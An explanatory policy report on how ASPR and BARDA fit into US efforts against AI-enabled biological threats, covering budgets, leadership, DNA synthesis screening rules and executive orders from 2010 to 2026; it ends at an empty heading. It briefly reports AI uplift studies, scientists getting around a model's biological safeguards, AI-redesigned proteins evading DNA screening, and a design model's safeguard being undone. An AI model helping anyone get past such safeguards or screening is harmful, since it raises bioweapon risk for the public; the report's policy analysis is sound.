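# The role of ASPR and BARDA in US policy on AI-enabled biological threats

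## What are ASPR and BARDA, and what does AI change for them?

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the division of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that prepares for health emergencies and coordinates the federal medical response to them. These emergencies include hurricanes, new infectious diseases, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which is part of ASPR, pays companies to take vaccines, drugs and diagnostics through the late, expensive stages of development. Officials call these products medical countermeasures.

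Congress created ASPR and BARDA in 2006, after the anthrax letters of 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. A newer question is whether they suit a world in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps people design or produce harmful organisms. Other parts of the US government do most of the work to prevent that.

### Origins and legal duties

*Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), ASPR's blog post for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, traces the agency's origins through three laws. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 gave the national store of emergency medicines a statutory basis. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 strengthened the government's ability to develop and buy countermeasures. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 (PAHPA) put much of this under one official, the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response.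 It also gave that official the National Disaster Medical System, whose medical, veterinary and mortuary teams deploy when local services cannot cope.

Section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act establishes the post of assistant secretary. ASPR's *The Immediate Office of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response* describes the assistant secretary as the health secretary's principal adviser on preparing for and responding to public health emergencies. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) adds the operational roles of developing, buying and stockpiling countermeasures and coordinating the federal medical response. ASPR does not license laboratories or regulate AI developers, and its 2023 guidance on screening DNA orders was voluntary.

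### BARDA, the stockpile and PHEMCE

Few customers want a smallpox treatment in an ordinary year, so companies have little commercial reason to finish developing one. BARDA's job is to support that development. ASPR credits BARDA's support with 109 approvals, licensures and clearances from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A separate fund, Project BioShield, pays for purchases of countermeasures against threats, currently 17, that the Department of Homeland Security has formally identified.

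Many of the finished products go to the Strategic National Stockpile, which ASPR also runs. The stockpile dates from 1999 and holds medicines, vaccines, antitoxins and supplies that ordinary supply chains often do not carry. It may be the only source for some of them, according to ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026).

An interagency body, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), sets the priorities. HHS established it in 2006 and Congress wrote it into law in 2019. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes how the agencies divide the work. Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies first assess deliberate threats. The National Institutes of Health funds the basic science, BARDA takes on advanced development, and the FDA judges safety and effectiveness. The Centers for Disease Control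 and Prevention (CDC) plans how to use the products, and the stockpile stores some of them.

The 2026 funding figures below come from the operating plan that ASPR (2026) published in April, and the 2027 figures come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

| Budget line | Fiscal 2026, $ million | Request for fiscal 2027, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 |
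| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 |
| All of ASPR, including other lines | 3,693 | 3,337 |

Part of the proposed cut to BARDA is an accounting change, because the White House wants to move about $105 million of BARDA's salaries and expenses to a new administrative line. On a like-for-like basis, the cut is about $290 million, or 31%. The stockpile's apparent cut disappears after the same adjustment. The request also adds $317 million to another line, mainly for a reserve of pharmaceutical ingredients, so money would shift from developing new countermeasures to securing the supply of existing drugs. Congress may not agree to this. The House Appropriations Committee has proposed a bill that would increase ASPR's countermeasure funding by $105 million.

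Even the 2026 level is far below what the agencies say they need. PHEMCE estimates that a well-developed portfolio against all its priority threats would cost $66.9 billion over five years, and ASPR projects a shortfall of $33.5 billion if funding stays flat. For BARDA alone, the agencies seek $33.2 billion over the next three years, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, compared with the $5.3 billion it would get at 2026 levels. These estimates come from the agencies that would spend the money, so they are best treated as upper estimates. But ASPR (2026) also acknowledges in PHEMCE's multiyear budget that stockpile funding has not kept pace with requirements, while up to thirteen newly developed products are due to enter the stockpile by fiscal 2029.

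### Leadership and law in late 2026

ASPR has had no Senate-confirmed head since President Trump's second term began in January 2025. John Knox, then principal deputy assistant secretary, signed the agency's budget request in April 2026. That month the White House announced Sean Kaufman as its nominee to lead the agency. He specializes in preventing the spread of infectious disease and had been a senior adviser at the CDC, according to ASTHO's *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026).

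The Senate health committee advanced Kaufman's nomination on July 30 by 12 votes to 11. The nomination nearly failed because of his past statements on vaccines. According to Roll Call's *CDC, public health preparedness nominees advance in Senate* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, said Kaufman had agreed to stay out of vaccine policymaking and not to be the "ultimate decision-maker" on mRNA vaccine research. That is an odd restriction for someone who would oversee BARDA, and it leaves unclear who would make those decisions in an emergency.

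On October 22, ASPR (2026) quoted Kaufman as principal deputy, Knox's former title. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* also gives Kaufman that title and lists Gary Disbrow as director of BARDA. Kaufman therefore seems to be leading ASPR as principal deputy, without Senate confirmation.

HHS announced in March 2025 that it would move ASPR into the CDC, but that plan appears to have been dropped. The president's budget for fiscal 2027 instead re-establishes ASPR as a separate division, according to HFMA's *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis for hospital finance managers. ASPR's *Ready When America Needs Us* (2026) shows that the agency was still running the disaster medical system within HHS in November 2026.

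Congress renewed PAHPA in 2013 and 2019, but let it lapse in 2023 and has not renewed it since. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, blames the slow progress on the size of the bill. On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new reauthorization bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, says the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and for the companies that make countermeasures. The lapse did not abolish ASPR, and Congress still funds it year by year. But the new bill has little time, because it will expire if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

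### Two ways AI could raise the risk

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, separates two dangers. General-purpose chatbots could give untrained people guidance that used to require an expert, which mainly increases the number of people who could attempt a known type of attack. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, could help someone make a pathogen more harmful or create one that does not exist in nature. The people they help would probably already have skills.

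The evidence on chatbots is the stronger of the two. In an April 2025 study that CSIS describes, researchers from SecureBio, MIT and other institutions tested models on troubleshooting complex virology protocols. OpenAI's o3, which has long been superseded, outscored 94% of the expert virologists. In a test by Anthropic, participants used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work on planning and acquiring a biological weapon. The company had set 80% as the score at which a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee scored 91%, but the participants' average was below 80%.

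More recent trials appear to have moved further in the same direction. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) reported that people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger acquisition plans when they had access to a frontier model. It gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the claim is hard to weigh. Scoring written answers also doesn't show how many participants could have carried out their plans in a laboratory.

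Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around biological safeguards in its models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The company did not assert that the scientists meant harm. The episode shows that safeguards can fail in actual use, but it provides little evidence about terrorists.

The clearest result on design tools came in late 2025, when researchers showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs failed to detect the new sequences, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recounts. The design models are also hard to safeguard. Evo's developers tried to make it safer by withholding certain data, but CSIS reports that users could undo this safeguard after release. The model's successor, Evo 2, was released in February 2025 and learned from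 more than 128,000 genomes. Still, CSIS judged in 2025 that designing a new, highly contagious and lethal organism was considerably beyond the best systems of the time. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so this judgment may already be out of date, or may soon be.

Skeptics point out that a DNA sequence on a screen infects nobody. Someone has to turn it into physical material and test whether it behaves as the model predicted, and the Congressional Research Service cautions that AI-generated designs may not be viable at all. Past cases offer mixed evidence on how hard this lab work is. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s with millions of dollars and fewer than two dozen technical staff, and failed. But in 2017 two Canadian scientists, both experts, rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus for only about $100,000, using DNA fragments ordered by mail.

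The skeptics' argument seems stronger against design tools than against chatbots. A novel design still has to work in living systems, whereas the most worrying use of a chatbot is to help with the practical work itself, which the virology test tried to measure. Laboratory automation could also weaken the barrier, since some facilities can now run experiments with little human involvement. Neither the Commission nor the Congressional Research Service describes a case in which someone produced a dangerous agent with AI's help. It seems reasonable to conclude that AI now gives real help with knowledge and planning, but how much it changes what people can make remains uncertain.

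### Four tasks, several agencies

Because the physical step matters so much, the government can intervene at several points. It can test AI models, control materials and research, detect outbreaks, and respond with countermeasures, but ASPR leads only the response.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, is the main body for testing models. Its position is fairly weak. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense notes that no federal rule requires developers to assess biological risk before they release a model. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls for making such tests mandatory, with CAISI or a similar body setting the standards.

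No single agency is responsible for controls on materials and research. *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026) discusses the problem of laboratory oversight under the heading "No One in Charge". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy leads on policy, including the 2026 rules on high-risk research, and NIST is writing the technical standards for DNA screening. Only the Federal Select Agent Program has enforceable legal penalties, and it covers a fixed list of pathogens and toxins.

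The CDC is mainly responsible for detecting human disease, and the Department of Agriculture for detecting disease in animals and plants. Their data are hard to combine, and Friedrichs wants Congress or the administration to give the CDC a mandate to integrate them. BARDA plays a small part in detection by funding diagnostics. Late detection delays ASPR's response, even if the stockpile holds good drugs.

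The two AI dangers put different demands on that response. If chatbots help more people produce a known agent, the countermeasures BARDA has already funded remain useful, and the main challenge is having enough of them and delivering them quickly. If someone uses a design tool to create an agent outside the 17 listed threats, the right drug or vaccine may not exist. ASPR can get advice on such changes from the 13-member National Biodefense Science Board, whose remit includes advances in biotechnology and genetic engineering. But the board can only advise, and most of BARDA's work still starts from a list of threats.

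## What did ASPR do about AI and biology under the Biden administration?

ASPR's main contribution was guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Public Comment Response to RFI* describes DNA synthesis as a key bottleneck in turning digital designs into biological reality. Checking orders at the point of sale works the same way whether a person or an AI model designed the sequence, as long as the screening software recognizes it.

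### Screening guidance from 2010 to 2023

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private groups developed software to check DNA orders after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. HHS issued voluntary guidance in October 2010, after industry had started screening. Epstein and colleagues call the whole history "a progression of reactive steps". One of them, Matt Sharkey, appears to be the ASPR official listed as the contact for the later guidance, so this criticism may come partly from an insider.

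According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the 2010 version applied only to sellers of double-stranded DNA. HHS recommended that they look for stretches of at least 200 base pairs that were unique to pathogens and toxins on the federal select agent and export control lists. Laboratories later became better at assembling long sequences from short pieces and at converting RNA into DNA, and more of them bought benchtop machines to make their own DNA.

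HHS asked for comments on a revision of its screening guidance in August 2020, during the first Trump administration, and published a draft in April 2022. ASPR issued the final version, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), on October 13, 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI (EO 14110) seventeen days later, so the order built on the 2023 HHS Guidance and did not cause it. The guidance doesn't mention AI.

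Under the guidance, sellers should confirm every customer's identity and screen every order of 200 nucleotides or more for "sequences of concern". At a minimum, these are sequences from pathogens and toxins on the two federal lists. HHS also wanted sellers to include any other sequence known to make an organism harmful, "as soon as it is practical to do so".

The recommended screening method is called Best Match:

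1. The software divides the order into stretches of 200 nucleotides. It also translates each stretch into protein in all six possible ways, because a cell can start reading at three positions on either strand.
2. It searches a database for the known sequence most similar to each stretch. The closest match counts even if the resemblance is weak.
3. If the closest match belongs to a listed pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. It makes an exception if the same sequence also occurs in an unlisted organism, because dangerous and harmless microbes share many genes.

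HHS recommended that sellers shorten the stretch they screen to 50 nucleotides by October 2026. Because a customer could still order smaller fragments and join them, HHS encouraged sellers to check whether the fragments in each customer's orders overlap in a way that would allow this. It also wanted the industry to find ways to detect a customer who splits an order among several companies. That is much harder, because competitors would have to share information about confidential orders.

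When an order is flagged, the seller can ask about its intended use and look for evidence that the customer is legitimate, such as a grant number, a publication record or the name of a biosafety officer. If doubts remain, HHS says the seller should refuse the order and contact the FBI. It also says sellers should keep records for at least three years, or longer, such as eight years, if the burden is reasonable.

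The 2023 version also covers customers and equipment makers. Customers should tell the seller in advance if they know an order contains a sequence of concern, pass the material only to people with a legitimate use for it, and record each transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesizers should sell only to verified customers and build sequence screening and user authentication into the machines. These measures matter because a laboratory with its own machine no longer needs to order from an outside company. HHS also warned manufacturers not to store an unencrypted database of dangerous sequences on the device, since it could help an attacker.

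Best Match is weak against AI-designed sequences because it depends on resemblance to known sequences. In 2023, HHS warned that malicious customers might engineer harmful proteins with "completely novel sequences". It encouraged companies to develop software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence would do, but ASPR had no power to require them to do so. The late-2025 research on AI-redesigned proteins confirmed the weakness.

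### What the AI order assigned, and to whom

Section 4.4 of EO 14110 dealt with AI and weapons of mass destruction. Biden assigned its six main tasks as follows (OSTP is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy).

| Provision | Who led | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4(a)(i) | Department of Homeland Security | Evaluate how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and report to the president | Late April 2024 |
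| 4.4(a)(ii) | Department of Defense | Hire the National Academies to study AI's effect on biosecurity, including the risks of training models on biological data | Contract by late February 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(i) | OSTP | Write a framework to encourage DNA sellers to screen orders | Late April 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Start work with industry on technical specifications, database security and ways to check compliance | Late April 2024 |
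| 4.4(b)(iii) | Agencies that fund life-sciences research | Require funded researchers to buy from sellers that follow the framework | 180 days after the framework |
| 4.4(b)(iv) | Department of Homeland Security | Develop stress tests for screening systems, then report on the results every year | 180 days after the framework |

HHS led none of these tasks by itself. OSTP and NIST had to consult the health secretary on the framework and the technical work, and HHS had to apply the funding condition because it includes the National Institutes of Health. ASPR, which Section 4.4 doesn't name, influenced the order mostly through a document it had just published. Biden told OSTP to draw on existing government guidance where appropriate, and ASPR's document was the most relevant.

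Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department published it in June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The office concluded that AI lowers the barrier to experiments that design new molecules, which raises the risk of chemical and biological attacks. It also found that some of the chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates and invented false information, as Axios reported in *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*. The second finding is more likely to be out of date, because AI has advanced so much since early 2024.

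The recommendations were mostly about cooperation. They included building consensus across agencies and protecting people who report vulnerabilities, according to GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. CDO Magazine reported that the office also urged agencies and companies to use AI to design and test medical countermeasures, a recommendation directly relevant to BARDA.

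### One DNA order under the 2024 Framework

OSTP (2024) released its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on April 29, 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, OSTP based the requirements on the 2023 HHS Guidance. The major change was that, as a condition of federal life-sciences funding, researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that followed the Framework.

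Suppose that in the first days of May 2025, a university laboratory with a federal grant wants 1,200 nucleotides of a gene from a listed virus, in order to develop a diagnostic test. The order would go roughly like this:

1. The laboratory looks for a seller that has attested to following the Framework. The seller can post the statement on a public website or send it to both the customer and the funding agency, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) explains. Twist Bioscience (2024), a DNA manufacturer, issued such a statement on September 16, 2024. Its chief executive attested that the company screens orders and customers, reports suspicious orders, keeps records and protects its information.
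2. The seller confirms the identity of the laboratory, as it would for any order.
3. The seller's software finds that the closest match is the listed virus and flags the order. OSTP lets sellers exempt sequences with no known risk of causing disease or poisoning, but assume that this one doesn't qualify.
4. The seller checks whether the laboratory has a legitimate use for the sequence. The laboratory can speed this up by sending its grant number and research plan with the order.
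5. If the answers are satisfactory, the seller ships the DNA and keeps a record. If they aren't, it reports the order to the authorities.

Most of these steps would have been the same at a careful company following the 2023 HHS Guidance. The first step differed because a funded laboratory could no longer choose a cheaper seller that skipped screening, which gave sellers a commercial reason to comply. The Framework did much less about customers without federal funding, who could still buy from a company that had made no attestation. This left a serious gap, because a terrorist is unlikely to have federal research funding.

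The Framework also relied on companies to describe their own compliance. OSTP asked them to update their statements every year and to tell customers if they stopped complying. Twist Bioscience promised to tell customers within 72 hours. But a company could sign its statement in good faith and still have software that missed dangerous sequences. The stress tests that Biden assigned to Homeland Security were meant to deal with this problem.

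The funding condition had barely taken effect when the policy changed. Agencies were originally supposed to apply it by late October 2024, but OSTP added a grace period until April 2025. Rutgers gave its researchers an effective date of April 29, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed EO 14292, which ordered OSTP to revise or replace the Framework within 90 days. Counting from the Rutgers date, the condition had been in effect for six days, far too short a time to show whether it changed what laboratories bought or stopped any dangerous orders.

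### The HHS AI plan and the end of EO 14110

In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, HHS published its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2025), which summarizes the AI work each division would do. ASPR and the CDC were to coordinate the use of AI in public health emergencies. The plan also describes ASPR's existing job of coordinating cybersecurity for the health sector. Neither role involves preventing people from using AI to make a pathogen.

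In the plan, HHS acknowledged that AI could help people design harmful agents more easily than traditional research does, and that the Framework's matching method might miss those agents' DNA. In response, the chapter on medical research commits HHS to monitoring harmful uses and to "consider vetting" predictive methods for screening, but it assigns neither task to a particular division and sets no dates. The chapter also notes that automated laboratory procedures could reduce the skill needed to handle dangerous biological materials, but it presents this mainly as a threat to the scientific workforce. A biosecurity analyst would probably worry more that less skilled people could then handle those materials.

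President Trump revoked EO 14110 that same month. This withdrew all the instructions in section 4.4, including the one for Homeland Security's yearly reports on stress tests. It also removed the basis for a reporting requirement in section 4.2, under which the Commerce Department was to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety test results, including any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was one of the few federal measures aimed specifically at biological design tools.

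Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel the 2023 HHS Guidance, which ASPR had issued independently. NIST's work on screening standards also continued, and the Congressional Research Service described it as active in November 2026. The Framework formally remained in effect too, so its funding condition, which the order had required, took effect three months after the revocation.

Epstein and colleagues write that EO 14292 "countermanded" the funding requirements and left the future of screening uncertain, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says the order renewed the funding provision. Both descriptions are fair, because Trump kept the idea of tying federal money to screening but ordered the rules rewritten.

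### Two bills to give ASPR or HHS an AI duty

Neither the executive order nor the HHS plan gave ASPR the job of assessing AI-enabled biological threats, so assigning it that job would have required something else, such as a new law. Senators Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, proposed such a law in July 2023, three months before EO 14110. Representatives Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Republican, led the House version, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

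The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) would have added a subsection to section 2811, the law that establishes the assistant secretary who leads ASPR. The assistant secretary would have had to assess whether advances in AI, including open-source models and large language models, could help someone intentionally or unintentionally develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. The assistant secretary would also have had to carry out "strategic initiatives or activities" to address the risk.

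The bill was weaker than its title suggests. It included no funding, no deadline and no power to obtain information from AI companies. It listed monitoring catastrophic biological risks and publishing a summary in the National Health Security Strategy only as things the new activities "may include", so ASPR could have complied without telling the public what it had found.

The Senate version went to the health committee, and Congress Docket's 2023 entry for the bill shows no action after that. The House version stopped at the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

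Markey and Budd also introduced a companion bill in 2023, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, and reintroduced it in February 2025 (Office of Senator Markey, *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, 2025). It would give the health secretary 180 days to write a strategy that sets measurable goals, identifies gaps in preparedness and explains how to fill them, according to LegisTrack's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025). The secretary could presumably pass this task to ASPR. The strategy would have to cover biological weapons and treatment-resistant pathogens, and the secretary would have to consult AI experts and developers of countermeasures.

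The new version was still in committee in November 2025 and will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it. Congress may also have shifted its attention elsewhere. Of the bills the Congressional Research Service highlighted in November 2026, two would assign work on AI and biology to NIST, and a third would add engineered biology to the next biodefense threat assessment.

The sponsors argued mainly that the government should act early. Markey said it had "fallen behind before" on emerging technologies, according to his office's *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023). The Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security endorsed the risk assessment bill, according to the same announcement. The supporters Markey's office quoted explained why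 the risk should be studied but said little about why ASPR should study it.

There is a reasonable case for having ASPR assess the risk. It would have to respond to an attack, it has experience with DNA screening, and it oversees BARDA. If an assessment showed that AI made a certain kind of pathogen more likely, ASPR could use the result to decide which drugs and vaccines to fund, while a report from another department might never affect those decisions.

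The case against giving ASPR the assessment is that it is poorly placed to do it. ASPR doesn't test AI models, and the bill would not have given it access to them. Homeland Security already assesses deliberate threats for the countermeasures program, and it produced its own report on AI less than a year after the senators introduced their bill. A second assessment could have duplicated that work or contradicted it. The methods were also unsettled. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, asked what framework experts would use to compare biological risk with and without AI tools. With no new money or staff, ASPR would have struggled to answer that question.

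The second bill seems better designed than the first. Agencies with access to AI models and intelligence can judge how the threat is changing, while HHS plans for the consequences. ASPR would still need those agencies to share their findings early enough to influence what BARDA buys, because a new vaccine or drug can take years to develop.

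## Who has been responsible for prevention since 2025?

OSTP, the White House science office, has led most of the policy work. The Commerce Department has received most of the technical work, mainly through NIST. HHS kept a few duties and could assign at least one of them to ASPR.

### EO 14292 and the AI Action Plan

President Trump's EO 14292 of May 2025 is mainly about dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, such as by helping it spread or resist drugs. Trump suspended federal funding for work that might qualify until a new policy was in place. He gave OSTP 90 days to replace the 2024 Framework, 120 days to replace the Biden administration's policy on risky pathogen research, and 180 days to produce a strategy for research that isn't federally funded.

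The research policy came more than ten months late and the screening policy 15 months late. Private research seems to have received even less attention. In July 2026, the administration wrote that an interagency working group would explore further measures, and that stopping all such research would require a new law. ASPR's visible role was small. It posted a notice on its screening page that agencies would revise or replace the Framework, and promised to update the page when they had.

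The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan included a short section on biosecurity. It warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules", a line quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The plan proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and having the government enforce this instead of accepting suppliers' own assurances.

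OSTP would also work with industry on a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. This could help catch a buyer who splits a dangerous order among several companies, a problem HHS raised in 2023. CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing center, would work with security agencies and researchers on tests for national security risks.

None of these jobs went to ASPR. Leaving ASPR out is easier to defend for model testing, where it has no track record, than for DNA screening, where it had issued the guidance on which the 2024 Framework was based.

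### White House staffing and the August 2026 initiative

One possible reason for the missed deadlines is that few people were left to do the work. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*) that as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biosecurity by the end of Biden's term. Cuts and reorganizations quickly shrank the team after Trump returned, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in included two CIA staffers who knew little about the field, a part-time worker from the research organization RAND, and a junior fellow without a security clearance.

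The White House also removed everyone from its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and closed a health security unit in the National Security Council. Reorganizations broke up biological threat teams at the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. These losses matter because no single agency is in charge of biosecurity, so someone has to coordinate the agencies that share responsibility for it.

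The former officials spoke anonymously, but three of the four had worked for both Trump and Biden, which makes a purely partisan motive less likely. A White House official did not address questions about the staffing changes and mainly replied that the Biden-era screening policy was inadequate and technically limited despite the staff devoted to it. The criticism has some merit, since the 2024 Framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but it doesn't explain why the replacement took so long.

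The administration rebuilt some of this capacity in 2026. It revived the pandemic office in the spring, as Ebola spread in Africa. Officials also became more willing to oversee AI after new models that spring proved able to hack into computer networks. OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risks. But the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts.

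In August 2026, Politico reported that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a top HHS official. The Philadelphia Inquirer repeated this without naming the official, so it's unclear whether ASPR is involved. The official could equally come from the health secretary's office or the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

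*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, and released on July 28, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers a project if it pursues, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes and could also cause significant harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, making it easier to spread, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct agent.

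Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get funding after an outside review. The policy also bans funding for life-sciences research that involves countries, institutions or individuals on government lists of concern.

In its press release, HHS stressed that the new approach is based on the possible consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens. This is an advantage if AI can design organisms that no list includes. But the policy mostly does not restrict the design stage. A federally funded team may build an AI model and use it to design a new form of a virus, unless an entity of concern is involved. The restrictions start when the team proposes to make or modify an agent that meets the definition.

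There is a good argument for drawing the line there, because a design does no harm until someone makes it, and the same models are useful for developing drugs and vaccines. But others can use a published design or model, including people with no federal funding to lose under this policy. OSTP is supposed to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The passage that creates the group doesn't list its members or give it any power to act on what it finds.

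ASPR used to lead the HHS group that reviewed risky pathogen research. Under a framework that HHS adopted in 2017, NIH referred proposals to create or use especially dangerous pathogens to that group. A 2024 OSTP policy superseded the government-wide guidance behind the framework. The new policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, but Trump ordered its replacement that month.

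Under the 2026 policy, the funding agencies must instead set up a single independent review body for the whole government. This body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, and the funding agency then decides. The review body may also audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous gain-of-function research.

The policy's sections on roles and oversight don't assign ASPR any task by name. The health secretary must help compile the lists of entities of concern and could ask ASPR to assist. Otherwise, ASPR's clearest job is to publish and explain the rules. On a web page with the same title as the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR summarizes the rules and stresses that they don't prohibit developing medical countermeasures.

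The rules do affect BARDA, because it funds life-sciences research. Developers of antiviral drugs, for example, often study how a virus becomes resistant to them, and conferring resistance to a treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Some of BARDA's projects could therefore need an outside review. Department heads can request a faster review if the work is needed to respond to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, and if its potential benefits exceed its risks.

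The policy's strictness in practice will depend on guidance that agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write. The 2025 suspension of funding stays in force until the guidance is written and the review system exists. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favors tighter controls, as saying that implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds.

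### How the 2026 NASS policy works

The research policy does not restrict most computational design, so much of prevention depends on screening DNA orders. The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (the 2026 NASS policy, also called NSTM-6) on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

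Suppliers must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a NIST-verified screener, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Much of this also appears in the 2023 HHS Guidance, and the larger changes are in who checks compliance.

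| | 2024 Framework | 2026 NASS policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers; HHS and the Department of Agriculture keep a public list of Adherent Suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
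| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. This is probably the biggest loss for ASPR, which had told the industry what to look for in its 2023 guidance. The new policy will supersede the relevant parts of that guidance once it is fully in force, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary by the compliance training company CITI Program.

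Maintaining the public list of suppliers is ASPR's main opportunity for a role in prevention. CITI Program describes this as a job for HHS, in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, but doesn't specify a division within HHS. ASPR would be a natural choice because it already knows the industry. But the work would be partly clerical, since NIST decides which screeners pass.

An institution that breaks the policy's rules could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

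The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027, so for much of the coming year screening will still depend heavily on what suppliers choose to do. According to the Congressional Research Service, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with its own screening protocol, has not yet decided how it will incorporate the policy.

### Criticisms of the NASS policy

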